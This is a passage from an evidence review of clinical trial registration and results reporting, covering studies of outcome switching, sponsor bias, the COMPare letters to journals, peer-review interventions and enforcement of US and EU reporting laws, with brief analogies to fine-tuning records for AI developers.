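These counts mix treatments that work with treatments that do not. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, addressed this by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which test similar treatments against the same outcome. Trials registered late or not at all showed larger benefits. Their odds ratios were on average 0.81 times those of trials registered on time, so where timely trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would give about 0.65. The confidence interval for the 0.81 figure ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no difference. Unregistered trials were also much smaller, with a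 median of 87 participants against 242 in those registered on time, and small trials often report larger effects for other reasons.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of manipulation in 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. If researchers report everything they find, p-values just below the 5% threshold for significance should be about as common as those just above it. Trials registered after they had started showed a sudden jump in results just below the threshold, but trials registered on time did not. Secondary outcomes, which have less at stake, showed no jump in either group.

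The difference persisted when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials from the same sponsor, so it is less likely to be explained by honest sponsors registering earlier. But a sponsor may register its more careful trials on time and its less careful ones late. The method also cannot distinguish adjusting an analysis until the result is significant from withholding results that are not significant.

### Who paid for the trial

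*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examined the role of funding. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, so a higher success rate in sponsored trials does not prove bias. Oostrom therefore compared trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, which made Effexor, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

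Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial. Trial length, dose and type of patient explained almost none of this difference, but unpublished trials explained much more. When Oostrom added the few unpublished trials whose results were available, the difference fell by 20%. Under stronger assumptions about how many others were missing, it fell by as much as 90%.

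If hidden trials cause most of the sponsor's advantage, registration should reduce it. The advantage was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005, the year the journals began to require registration, and about 0.07 in later trials. Among trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov it was close to zero, though only 12% of the sample was registered and that estimate is imprecise. The decline was gradual and continued after the 2007 law. Oostrom concludes that registration may have helped, but that its effect is hard to separate from those of new reporting duties and changing attitudes.

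Oostrom's figures may not apply to the rest of medicine. Psychiatric trials rely on ratings of patients' symptoms, which leave more room for judgment than a count of deaths. Preliminary figures presented at the Peer Review Congress, from a database covering many fields, also show larger effects in commercially funded trials. However, the odds ratios in those trials were only about 10% more favourable.

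### How much registration caused

The FDA comparisons give good evidence that companies now hide fewer unfavourable trials of drugs that win approval. Registration probably contributed, since a trial with a public entry is harder to hide, and the results from Oostrom and from Decker and Ottaviani fit that explanation. None of these studies can show what registration would have achieved without the legal duty to post results or the bad publicity of those years. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, which found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias.

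The stronger claim, that registration turned positive trials into null ones, has much less support. The fall from 57% to 8% in the heart trials is too large to credit to registration alone, because most of the later trials began before the registry opened. Comparisons of registered with unregistered trials also found small or uncertain differences. Nor did registration ensure that results came out. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% of them had results in the collection of published and unpublished trials she studied, which ran to 2015.

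## Checking papers against the registry: COMPare and trials of peer review

Readers who find a mismatch between a trial's paper and its registry entry cannot correct it themselves. In 2015, researchers at the University of Oxford checked every trial published in five leading journals over six weeks and told the editors about each mismatch. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* covers 89 studies of mismatches, and the Oxford study was the only one that tried to get published papers corrected.

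### COMPare's 58 letters

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 67 trials that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT guidelines, which ask authors to disclose and explain any change made to a trial's outcomes after the trial has started.

For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began. If none was public, they used the registry entry from before the start. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and for any new ones. This took between one and seven hours per trial, and at least three people checked each one. A change that the authors declared counted as correct reporting. Where the team found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a short letter listing them, without comment on motives, and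 posted their assessments online.

The COMPare team wrote letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%), far more than the usual estimate of about one paper in three, mainly because the team counted secondary outcomes as well as primary ones. Only 13 trials (19%) failed to report a planned primary outcome anywhere. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, the papers reported 55%. They also contained 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new, more than five per trial.

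| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 (40%) |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted their letters online at once. *The Lancet* gave readers only two weeks to write in and had no quick way to post comments. It printed its 16 letters after an average of 150 days. The median delay across all 23 published letters was 99 days, and by then many doctors had presumably read the trial reports.

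Only one letter led a journal to correct its account of a trial's outcomes. The *BMJ* issued a 149-word correction to a report of a computerised therapy trial but did not correct a second trial report with similar problems. *Annals* corrected a statement that one trial's protocol was available on request, after the drug company Gilead told the team that the protocol was confidential.

The two journals that published no letters had the best record on primary outcomes, together reporting 45 of 50 correctly (90%), compared with 29 of 47 (62%) at the other three. A journal's willingness to print criticism is therefore a poor guide to how carefully it handles a trial's main result, though the *BMJ* and *Annals* contributed only eight trials between them.

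### The editors' reasons for refusing

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues posted their correspondence with the *New England Journal* online. Their first letter was about a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The paper reported four of the ten planned secondary outcomes. A deputy editor replied that the journal had little room for letters and had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. In a second reply, he added that papers had no room for every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. In later refusals, the journal said its editors had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that called for a correction.

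The journal's point about importance was reasonable, since a missing secondary outcome usually matters less than a switched primary one, and the journal had reported all but one of its primary outcomes correctly. It had also made comparison easier than its rivals had, because a pre-trial protocol was publicly available for 19 of its 22 trials. Its argument about space is weaker, because the same papers included 63 undeclared new outcomes. Also, few readers will spend several hours checking a paper that they expect the journal to have checked.

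The editors of *Annals* raised a more basic objection, that planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong" and that COMPare seemed to treat any later change as a sign of bad science. Some plans do need correcting, but COMPare accepted every change that authors declared. Its main complaint was about undeclared changes, which the objection does not address. Authors can replace a bad outcome and say so in a sentence, but in the *Annals* papers they had declared only 6% of the new outcomes as new.

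*Annals* also argued that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that protocols are a better guide. COMPare agreed and used protocols where it could. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so outsiders could check the papers only against the registry. In April 2016 the journal began to require authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had planned before COMPare complained.

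*JAMA* objected that the letters were repetitive and counted outcomes without naming them. The team then removed the repetition and named every outcome, but *JAMA* published none of the revised letters either. Its editors had already written that they would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out a mismatch with the registry or a missing secondary outcome. They thought errors in registry entries were mainly a matter for the people who run the registries.

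### Disputed discrepancies

Editors and researchers also disputed some of the discrepancies COMPare reported. In a hepatitis C trial, one planned outcome was whether patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. COMPare marked it as missing. The *New England Journal*'s editors pointed to a table with results for week 4, but those results came from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment.

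Goldacre and colleagues say the journal's editors were wrong on all nine points they raised about two trials. The team admits to two errors among 756 discrepancies. No independent referee ruled on these disputes, so both counts are the team's own, but anyone can check them against the published data sheets.

Other disagreements were about what should count as a discrepancy. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyse the replies of 20 research teams to the 23 published letters. One team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years and objected that COMPare treated each date as a separate outcome. Under that rule, its paper contained 21 undeclared outcomes. The rule guards against researchers choosing which date to report based on the result, but it also makes a paper that reports every follow-up visit look worse than one that replaces a single primary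 outcome without disclosure.

The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, replied that they had listed all their reported outcomes before they learned which patients had taken which drug. This is a good answer to the suspicion of bias, but not to the complaint about disclosure.

COMPare also found that the PATHWAY-2 team had filed different outcomes in different places at about the same time. Researchers with several plans on file can point to whichever one matches their paper. An AI developer could do the same if it kept a private plan as well as a public one, so a fine-tuning record would need to be the only version that counts.

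The editors of *Annals* discouraged debate by posting a comment under four of the five letters. In it, they warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments and stated that COMPare's remarks on the trial did not merit a response. After that, no author discussed whether the paper had reported its planned outcomes. In all these cases, the editors who decided whether to publish a complaint worked for the journal that had accepted the paper.

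The team had planned to continue monitoring the journals but gave up because of the workload and the rejections. Its results cover six weeks at five prominent journals, and editors may have treated letters from a coordinated campaign differently from ordinary ones. Two team members had worked with the *BMJ* on an earlier transparency campaign. Goldacre and colleagues think the publicity may have improved journals' practice but had no data on this when they wrote.

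### Giving reviewers the registered outcome

Letters of complaint reach a journal after it has published the paper, but peer reviewers see the manuscript while its authors still need the journal's approval. Christopher Jones, who had also led the 2015 review of 27 surveys of mismatches, tested whether reviewers would act if somebody looked up the registry entry for them. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes this trial, known as PRE-REPORT.

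Thirteen medical journals took part. All of them began with their normal procedure and switched to the new one at different times, in random order. After the switch, reviewers received a sheet that showed whether and when the researchers had registered the trial, when they had enrolled the first patient, and which primary outcome was registered at that point. The editors who decided on each manuscript could also see the sheet. The reviewers did not know they were in a study.

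The journals received 419 eligible manuscripts and published 173. The published primary outcome matched a clear outcome registered in advance in 27 of 68 papers (40%) when reviewers had the sheet, and in 40 of 105 (38%) when they did not. After adjustment for differences between journals and changes over time, which this design requires, the estimated effect of the sheet was to lower the rate of matches by 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 15. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one, since a rise of 15 points would mean that more than half of the papers matched instead of 38%.

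The measure also limited how much the sheet could raise the match rate. A paper counted as a match only if the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling patients, and reviewers can't fix a late registration. Of the 173 published trials, 117 were registered in time, so the overall rate could not have exceeded 68%. Of those 117, 67 matched (57%), which left 50 to correct.

The journals could have raised the rate further by refusing trials registered late or not at all. They published 36% of the manuscripts with late registration (49 of 135) and 21% of those with no registration (7 of 33), compared with 47% of those registered on time. Editors could refuse these papers throughout, and in the second phase they had the relevant dates in front of them, but having that information was evidently not enough to make them act on it.

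### Reminding reviewers what to look for

Two larger trials tested a simpler measure, an email asking reviewers to check ten items that authors often report badly. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes both. CONSORT-PR covered reports of trial results at seven journals, and SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*. In each, the researchers randomly assigned manuscripts to the reminder or to normal review, then counted how many of the ten items the published articles reported adequately.

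In CONSORT-PR, the 122 articles in the reminder group adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% for the 121 other articles. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). In SPIRIT-PR, which had 178 articles, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3). These intervals are much narrower than PRE-REPORT's. Even the higher of the two upper limits, 8.0 points, is only about 0.8 of an extra item out of ten for the average article. However, both trials measured the completeness of reporting, which doesn't show whether an article switched outcomes.

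Speich and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the failure. Reviewers are busy and unpaid, and they usually come from the same field as the authors, so they may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do. Some may have missed the reminder, which came separately from the journal's invitation. Reviewers may also have asked for changes that the authors did not make. Readers cannot tell from the published articles which of these explanations are right.

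### Checklists and editorial checks

Editorial staff at *PLOS ONE* asked authors who submitted animal studies to complete a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines for reporting such research, and told them that a manuscript could not advance without it. But manuscripts whose authors ignored two requests went forward anyway, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) compared this procedure with the journal's normal one in 1,689 manuscripts, of which the journal accepted 672.

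Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with the completed form the journal had asked for. But no paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 39.5% of the parts that applied to it with the checklist and 36.8% without. Only the description of how the animals were kept clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%. If nobody reads the answers, a developer could likewise complete every field of a fine-tuning record without telling an auditor much.

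The *Nature* journals got better results from a compulsory checklist, introduced in May 2013 for papers at the revision stage. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (2019) compares animal studies submitted before and after that date. The share that reported on all four of the most important safeguards against bias, such as random assignment, rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181. In similar papers from other publishers, it stayed at about 1 in 180. Authors at the revision stage are close to acceptance and have a strong reason to cooperate, which may explain part of the contrast with *PLOS ONE*. However, the *Nature* papers were not assigned to the checklist at random, and more than four in five of those submitted after the change still did not report on all four safeguards.

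The most promising randomised result comes from *BMJ Open*. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT checked eight important items in each manuscript, including whether the authors had fully defined their outcomes. The student wrote specific requests, such as asking the authors to state exactly who did not know which treatment each patient received. The editor included these requests in the decision letter with the ordinary reviews.

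After revision, manuscripts with the extra check adequately reported an average of 1.43 more of the eight items than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). That gain, about 18 percentage points, is above the upper limit of CONSORT-PR's confidence interval, which was 8 points, although the two trials did not score the same items. Of the nine manuscripts that authors revised after the extra check, six reached the maximum score and two more improved.

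The trial had only 24 manuscripts, and editors rejected six, so those six had no revised versions to score. Blanco and colleagues gave the worst of the six the highest final scores, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. When they left the six out, the gain rose to 1.75 items. The gain disappeared under the least favourable assumption, but that assumption is unlikely because it requires every rejected manuscript in the normal group to have reached a perfect score.

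The evidence is less certain from an older trial in which a statistician checked manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues cite it, along with Blanco's trial, as evidence of a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues describe its effect as slight and smaller than its designers had hoped.

The check at *BMJ Open* may have worked better than a reminder to reviewers because its requests came with the editor's decision. But it also differed from a reminder because an expert spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript and told the authors exactly what to add. The student could not reject anything, and editors turned down three of 12 manuscripts in each group. No trial has compared the same check with and without the power to refuse a paper. The results fit the idea that authors respond to a specific request from somebody whose approval they need, but do not prove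 it.

None of these checklists or expert checks tested whether papers matched their registry entries. The closest attempt is *Discrepancy review* (2022), a feasibility study in which a reviewer's only task was to compare a manuscript with its registration and tell the authors what to correct or disclose. The team invited 18 journals. Five agreed, and two supplied a total of 21 manuscripts. Authors dealt with most of the comments. The first version of the check took a median of 105 minutes for a trial in a clinical registry, and a simplified version took 28. The study shows that journals can carry out such a check, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much switching the check would prevent.

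## Laws requiring trial results in the United States and Europe

Journals can check only the papers that researchers send them. In 2007 the US Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov by a deadline, even if they never published a paper. The European Union introduced a similar requirement, first in a 2012 guideline that carried no fines and later in a law covering trials started since early 2022. Sponsors in the United States and Europe left the results of thousands of trials unreported, and regulators have relied almost entirely on letters to get them.

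### The US law and its penalties

The US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, covers trials that assign people to an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or device and have some connection to the United States, such as a participating US hospital. It exempts phase 1 trials, which are mostly small, early safety tests, as well as device feasibility studies, behavioural studies and studies that only observe patients.

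The company, university or investigator responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The journals' rule is stricter, requiring registration before enrolment. Results are due a year after researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome, although the authorities can allow more time for good cause. Detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017, more than nine years after Congress passed the law. Sponsors need not report trials that ended before the regulations took effect if the product has never been approved.

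The FDA starts enforcement with a pre-notice, a letter telling the responsible party that a trial's results seem to be overdue and that the agency will check again after 30 days. If the results are still missing, the FDA can issue a notice of noncompliance, a formal finding that the party has broken the law. The recipient then has another 30 days to correct the violation, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties. After that, the FDA may seek a fine, which can exceed $10,000 for each day of violation, or go to court for an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

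Collecting a fine would be slow. In a letter answering a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the FDA (2024) said that it must gather evidence, arrange for witnesses and prove that a violation is more likely than not. The accused party has a right to a hearing before an administrative judge, and can then appeal to a government board and a federal court.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, has a simpler sanction: it can withhold further grant money from researchers until they report the results they owe. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) note in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* that the NIH had historically declined to take any enforcement action on its own.

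### How many US trials report

Early compliance was poor. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results on time for 13.4% of them and within five years for 38.3%, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Companies met the deadline for 17% of their trials, compared with 8.1% for trials sponsored by the NIH and 5.7% for those funded by other government bodies or universities.

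Later counts found higher reporting rates. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41% of trials due under the 2017 regulations had results on time, and 64% had results by the time of the count. In 2021 Ramachandran and colleagues cited estimates that about 60% of trials missed the deadline and that more than 30%, or almost 3,000 trials, had still not reported. The rise since 2015 is large, but the samples differ, and Anderson and colleagues had to judge which trials the law covered without the detailed regulations, which did not yet exist.

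The FDA (2026) estimated that results were still missing for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and "highly likely" to be covered. An independent tracker's estimate was lower, at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, a campaign for the release of trial results. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public tracker of this kind, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by name and ranks their sponsors.

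| Count | Results on time | Results by the time of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% (within five years) |
| DeVito and colleagues, 2020 | 41% | 64% |
| Estimates in Ramachandran and colleagues, 2021 | about 40% | under 70% |
| FDA, 2026 | not given | 70.4% |
| Independent tracker, 2026 | not given | 78.5% |

The 2026 figures differ at least partly because nobody can tell from the registry alone which trials the law covers. The FDA has no software that can decide this reliably, so its staff must check each trial against confidential documents before accusing anyone of a violation. People making a quick count have to use rules of thumb instead, and different rules will select different trials.

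The two figures may also cover different periods. The Oxford tracker covers trials due after January 2018. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose which years it examined or how many of the trials tested devices rather than drugs. Without those details, outsiders cannot reconcile the two figures. The same dispute would arise over AI if a law required fine-tuning records from some models but outsiders could not tell which ones.

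### What the FDA's letters achieved

Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom of information request to obtain all 58 pre-notices that the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Of these, 57 concerned missing results. By August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients had supplied the results. Those who did so after receiving the letter took a median of about three weeks.

The formal notices had a similar effect. The FDA issued its first in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, and two more that summer. All three recipients posted their results within a month. The NIH also added a public statement to Acceleron's registry entry saying that the company had broken the law, apparently the first time it had done this for any trial.

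Despite this success, the FDA sent few letters. It sent 57 pre-notices about results, while almost 3,000 trials had not reported theirs as of early 2021. Most of the pre-notices went to companies and some to universities, but none went to a federal agency, even though the NIH was responsible for many trials with missing results.

The 2023 petition asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year until compliance improved. The agency agreed that these letters were "very effective" but refused to commit to a number, because each one takes staff time needed for other work. It granted a request to publish the letters, and in December 2023 it posted all the earlier ones on its website. Publication takes little extra work and adds pressure on sponsors, because their competitors, patients and funders can now see who received a letter.

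The FDA finds most of its cases by searching its own databases together with the registry. Fewer than 5% of pre-notices came from inspections or complaints. The agency found few violations in more than 430 inspections between 2017 and October 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the share of trials missing from the registry unless the inspected sponsors were unusually careful.

### A randomised test of reminders

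Recipients of the FDA's letters might have posted their results anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many would have. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested a milder measure with a comparison group in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*. They took 379 trials without posted results and randomly assigned the people responsible to receive either an email about the legal requirement or nothing. The trials were in phase IV, meaning they tested products already on sale, and had at least one site in the United States.

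Six months later, results were available for 24% of the trials in the email group and 14% of the others. With about 190 trials in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is, by a simple calculation, roughly 2 to 18 percentage points. The email probably increased reporting, but by an uncertain amount, and about three-quarters of the trials in the email group still had no results.

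If the 57 recipients of the FDA's pre-notices had posted results at the same rate as the group that received no email, about eight would have done so within six months. More than 50 eventually did, and most of those who responded after the letter took only a few weeks. The two sets of trials differ and the FDA chose its recipients, so this comparison does not measure the letters' effect, but it makes it unlikely that most recipients were about to report anyway.

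The research team's emails asked investigators to answer a survey and reminded them of the duty to report. The FDA could fine the recipients of its letters, and in each letter it named a particular trial and said when it would check again. Any of these features could explain the stronger response to the FDA's letters. No randomised trial has compared the two kinds of message, so nobody knows how much the threat of a fine contributed.

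A later experiment in Berlin was less encouraging. Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2025, *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*) sent 92 investigators at the Charité university hospital a one-page assessment of each of their trials, 155 in all. Each page showed whether the team had registered the trial on time and posted its results, and explained how to fill any gaps. Most investigators who answered a survey found the material useful. Within a year, however, investigators had added a link from the registry to the published paper for only six trials, and had also posted summary results for just one of those six.

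The Berlin study had no control group, and the trials had ended five to eight years earlier, so some of the staff who knew the data had probably left. Investigators also complained of institutional obstacles. Franzen and colleagues concluded that awareness alone is probably not enough. Unlike the FDA's letters, their report cards carried no deadline or penalty, but the two efforts differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive evidence that deadlines or penalties matter.

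### The messages of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders on a much larger scale, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Most of these trials appeared to have no results in the registry, though some may have had results that had not yet passed its quality check. The agency asked the recipients to comply voluntarily before it considered further action.

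The FDA avoided its usual delay by contacting sponsors without first reviewing each trial. In a statement to the magazine *Undark*, which TranspariMED reproduces, the agency said it had searched the registry for trials that the law probably covered and sent automated emails. Sponsors that thought the law did not apply could check for themselves. TranspariMED had proposed this approach, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results.

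That forecast fits the randomised evidence. If an email raises reporting by 10 percentage points in six months, 3,000 trials would yield about 300 extra results. The figure could be higher, because this reminder came from the regulator, or lower, because sponsors that had ignored the law for years may be harder to persuade. TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and count how many respond. The FDA wrote to everyone it considered overdue, so the count will have no comparison group, unlike the trial by Maruani and colleagues.

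People disagree about why so many results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable findings. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on a blog about FDA law, Wicks and Clissold (2026) see missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is to report far more often than suppression. Some sponsors no longer exist. TranspariMED also thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where posting the results of a failed trial does little for researchers' careers.

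The right remedy depends on why sponsors fail to report. A reminder can help a sponsor that forgot, but a sponsor that is hiding a failed trial will probably report it only if it fears the consequences. Christopher Morten, a lawyer who worked on the petition, worried that the messages might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania called for fines.

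The FDA issued only a few more formal notices. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October. These two and the eight the agency had already listed bring the total to at least ten since 2021. The FDA's list showed no fines against the first eight recipients, and there is no record of any fine under the law.

### What a sponsor could expect to pay

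A rough calculation shows how little a sponsor has had to fear. Wicks and Clissold count 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. Subtracting the 58 sent by April 2021 leaves 174 in five years, or about 35 a year. If about 3,000 trials are overdue at any time, the chance that a given one draws a pre-notice in a year is

35 / 3,000 ≈ 1.2%

At that rate the FDA would need more than 80 years to write to all of them. The 250 letters a year that the petitioners wanted would have raised the chance to about 8%.

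Formal notices are much rarer. The agency issued eight between April 2021 and April 2026, or 1.6 a year, so the annual chance for an overdue trial is about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Now suppose that every notice had led to a fine of $1 million, which is $10,000 a day for 100 days. The expected penalty for leaving a trial unreported would have been

(1.6 / 3,000) × $1,000,000 ≈ $530 a year

This is probably less than the cost of the staff time to prepare the results, and the FDA has so far fined nobody. If it had imposed fines of $10,000 a day for a year for each of the 3,000 trials, the total would have been about $11 billion.

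A sponsor can ignore the deadline, wait for a pre-notice and then a formal notice, and post the results within the next 30 days. Even a strict regulator would collect little from a sponsor that did this, so such sponsors have little reason to fear the daily fine.

The calculation assumes that the FDA sends the letters at random, but the agency gives priority to repeat offenders, to trials in vulnerable groups such as children, and to products it has not approved, partly because its published reviews already describe the approved ones. Sponsors in these categories run a higher risk than the average suggests. The calculation also excludes embarrassment, legal costs and the worry that a dispute with the FDA could complicate a company's other business with the agency.

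The small expected fine makes the response to the pre-notices more striking. A letter tells a sponsor, until then one of thousands that nobody seemed to be watching, that the FDA has noticed its trial. The sponsor can then estimate the risk of ignoring the next letter.

### Public rankings and reminders in Europe

The European rules were simpler. Sponsors had to post results within 12 months for every trial in the EU Clinical Trials Register, except most phase 1 trials. The rules also covered older trials, back to 2004, and sponsors had until December 2016 to post any overdue results. But there were no fines, and regulators did little to tell universities and hospitals about the rules.

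Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, found that sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due by January 2018. The reporting rate was 68.1% for companies and 11.0% for other sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals. Experience also seemed to matter. The rate was 77.9% for the quarter of trials whose sponsors ran the most trials and 18.4% for the quarter whose sponsors ran the fewest.

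These figures leave out many trials because the registry was poorly maintained. Of the trials that every participating country had marked as finished, 29% had no completion date, so nobody could calculate when their results were due. Only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials without a date had posted results. A sponsor that left the date blank, on purpose or by accident, would not appear overdue.

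Along with the study, Goldacre and colleagues launched a public website, updated monthly, that ranked sponsors and listed each one's missing trials. Within two weeks, Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* (2018) reported that the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which ran the registry, planned to pursue late sponsors. The agency later began emailing individual investigators, and in June 2019 European authorities issued a joint statement on the value of posting results.

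Reporting rates then rose quickly. By May 2021, sponsors had reported results for 70.2% of the 13,709 trials due to report (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2021, *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*). By July 2022, the rate was 83.6% (Bruckner, 2022, *Clinical trial regulation in Europe*). Regulators still had no power to fine anyone over these older trials.

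Much of the increase came from universities and hospitals. Dal-Ré and colleagues followed 49 large non-commercial sponsors and found that the number of their trials with results rose from 147 in January 2018 to 1,332 in May 2021, or from 15% to 62% of those due. By then, the ten largest companies had reported results for 98.8% of their due trials.

National regulators also wrote to sponsors, using lists of overdue trials from the EMA. The Belgian regulator told Bruckner that sponsors had supplied results for 258 of the 577 trials on its list from the previous year. In Denmark, results were overdue for about 300 trials when the regulator increased its contact with sponsors, who then supplied results for about 230. Danish units that monitor hospital trials also gave sponsors technical help with posting, so the letters were not the only cause. Neither regulator left a group of sponsors uncontacted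 for comparison.

### Differences between countries

Comparing countries provides a further check, because sponsors across Europe faced the same EU rules and the same public ranking. In each of ten countries, Dal-Ré and colleagues looked at the five non-commercial sponsors with the most trials due to report results. The last column below comes from Bruckner's 2022 survey of regulators, which did not cover the United Kingdom's regulator.

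| Country | Due trials | Reported by May 2021 | Regulator actively contacting sponsors by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 495 | 93.6% | not surveyed |
| Belgium | 140 | 68.6% | yes |
| Germany | 230 | 57.8% | yes |
| Denmark | 300 | 40.0% | yes |
| Austria | 324 | 39.5% | yes |
| Sweden | 69 | 34.8% | no |
| Italy | 50 | 34.0% | no sign of it |
| Netherlands | 91 | 20.9% | yes |
| Spain | 39 | 10.3% | no sign of it |
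| France | 78 | 3.9% | no sign of it |

Sponsors in the five countries whose regulators were contacting them had together reported results for 46% of their due trials, compared with 20% in the four where regulators seemed to be doing little. The difference is weak evidence that letters lead sponsors to report results. The reporting figures are a year older than the survey, so regulators may have sent some of the letters after the period the figures cover. The French, Italian and Spanish regulators did not answer Bruckner's questions, and he inferred their inaction from the registry.

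British universities improved most. In January 2018 only two of the 14 large British non-commercial sponsors had reported more than 75% of their due trials, but by May 2021 all 14 had. Dal-Ré and colleagues suggest that campaigning and political interest may explain this. The AllTrials campaign for the release of trial results began in Britain, the tracker's developers worked there, and a House of Commons committee investigated missing results in 2018 and then pressed universities to explain themselves.

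A university that received such a letter from Parliament faced a public ranking, a named deadline and the prospect of questions from politicians at about the same time. British sponsors therefore showed that near-full reporting is possible without a single fine, but we can't tell which kind of pressure produced it. In the rest of Europe, where sponsors were ranked but faced no such pressure from Parliament, the reporting rate of large non-commercial sponsors rose from 8% to 43%. Some of that rise must be due to the regulators' own reminders.

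In April 2026, Britain's amended clinical trial regulations began requiring sponsors to register trials of medicines publicly and publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the end of the trial. The leading sponsors were already reporting nearly all their results, so the law may matter more for those that the earlier pressure missed. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

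France is still behind on reporting trial results. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, among trials completed there in 2021, 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector trials had results in registries within three years. The Paris public hospitals posted results for only one due trial between 2018 and 2021. After a critical report by French ministries, they promised to post results for all the trials they fund by 2028.

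### Europe's new law and its first results

The EU law that covers trials started since early 2022 allows national regulators to impose fines. The maximum fine ranges from €25,000 in Germany to €250,000 in Belgium, and several countries had not set an amount when Bruckner surveyed them. The procedures are also slow. German regulators must hear the sponsor's side before imposing a fine, and the sponsor can then appeal and take the case to the public prosecutor and the courts. The Danish regulator has to go to court for every fine.

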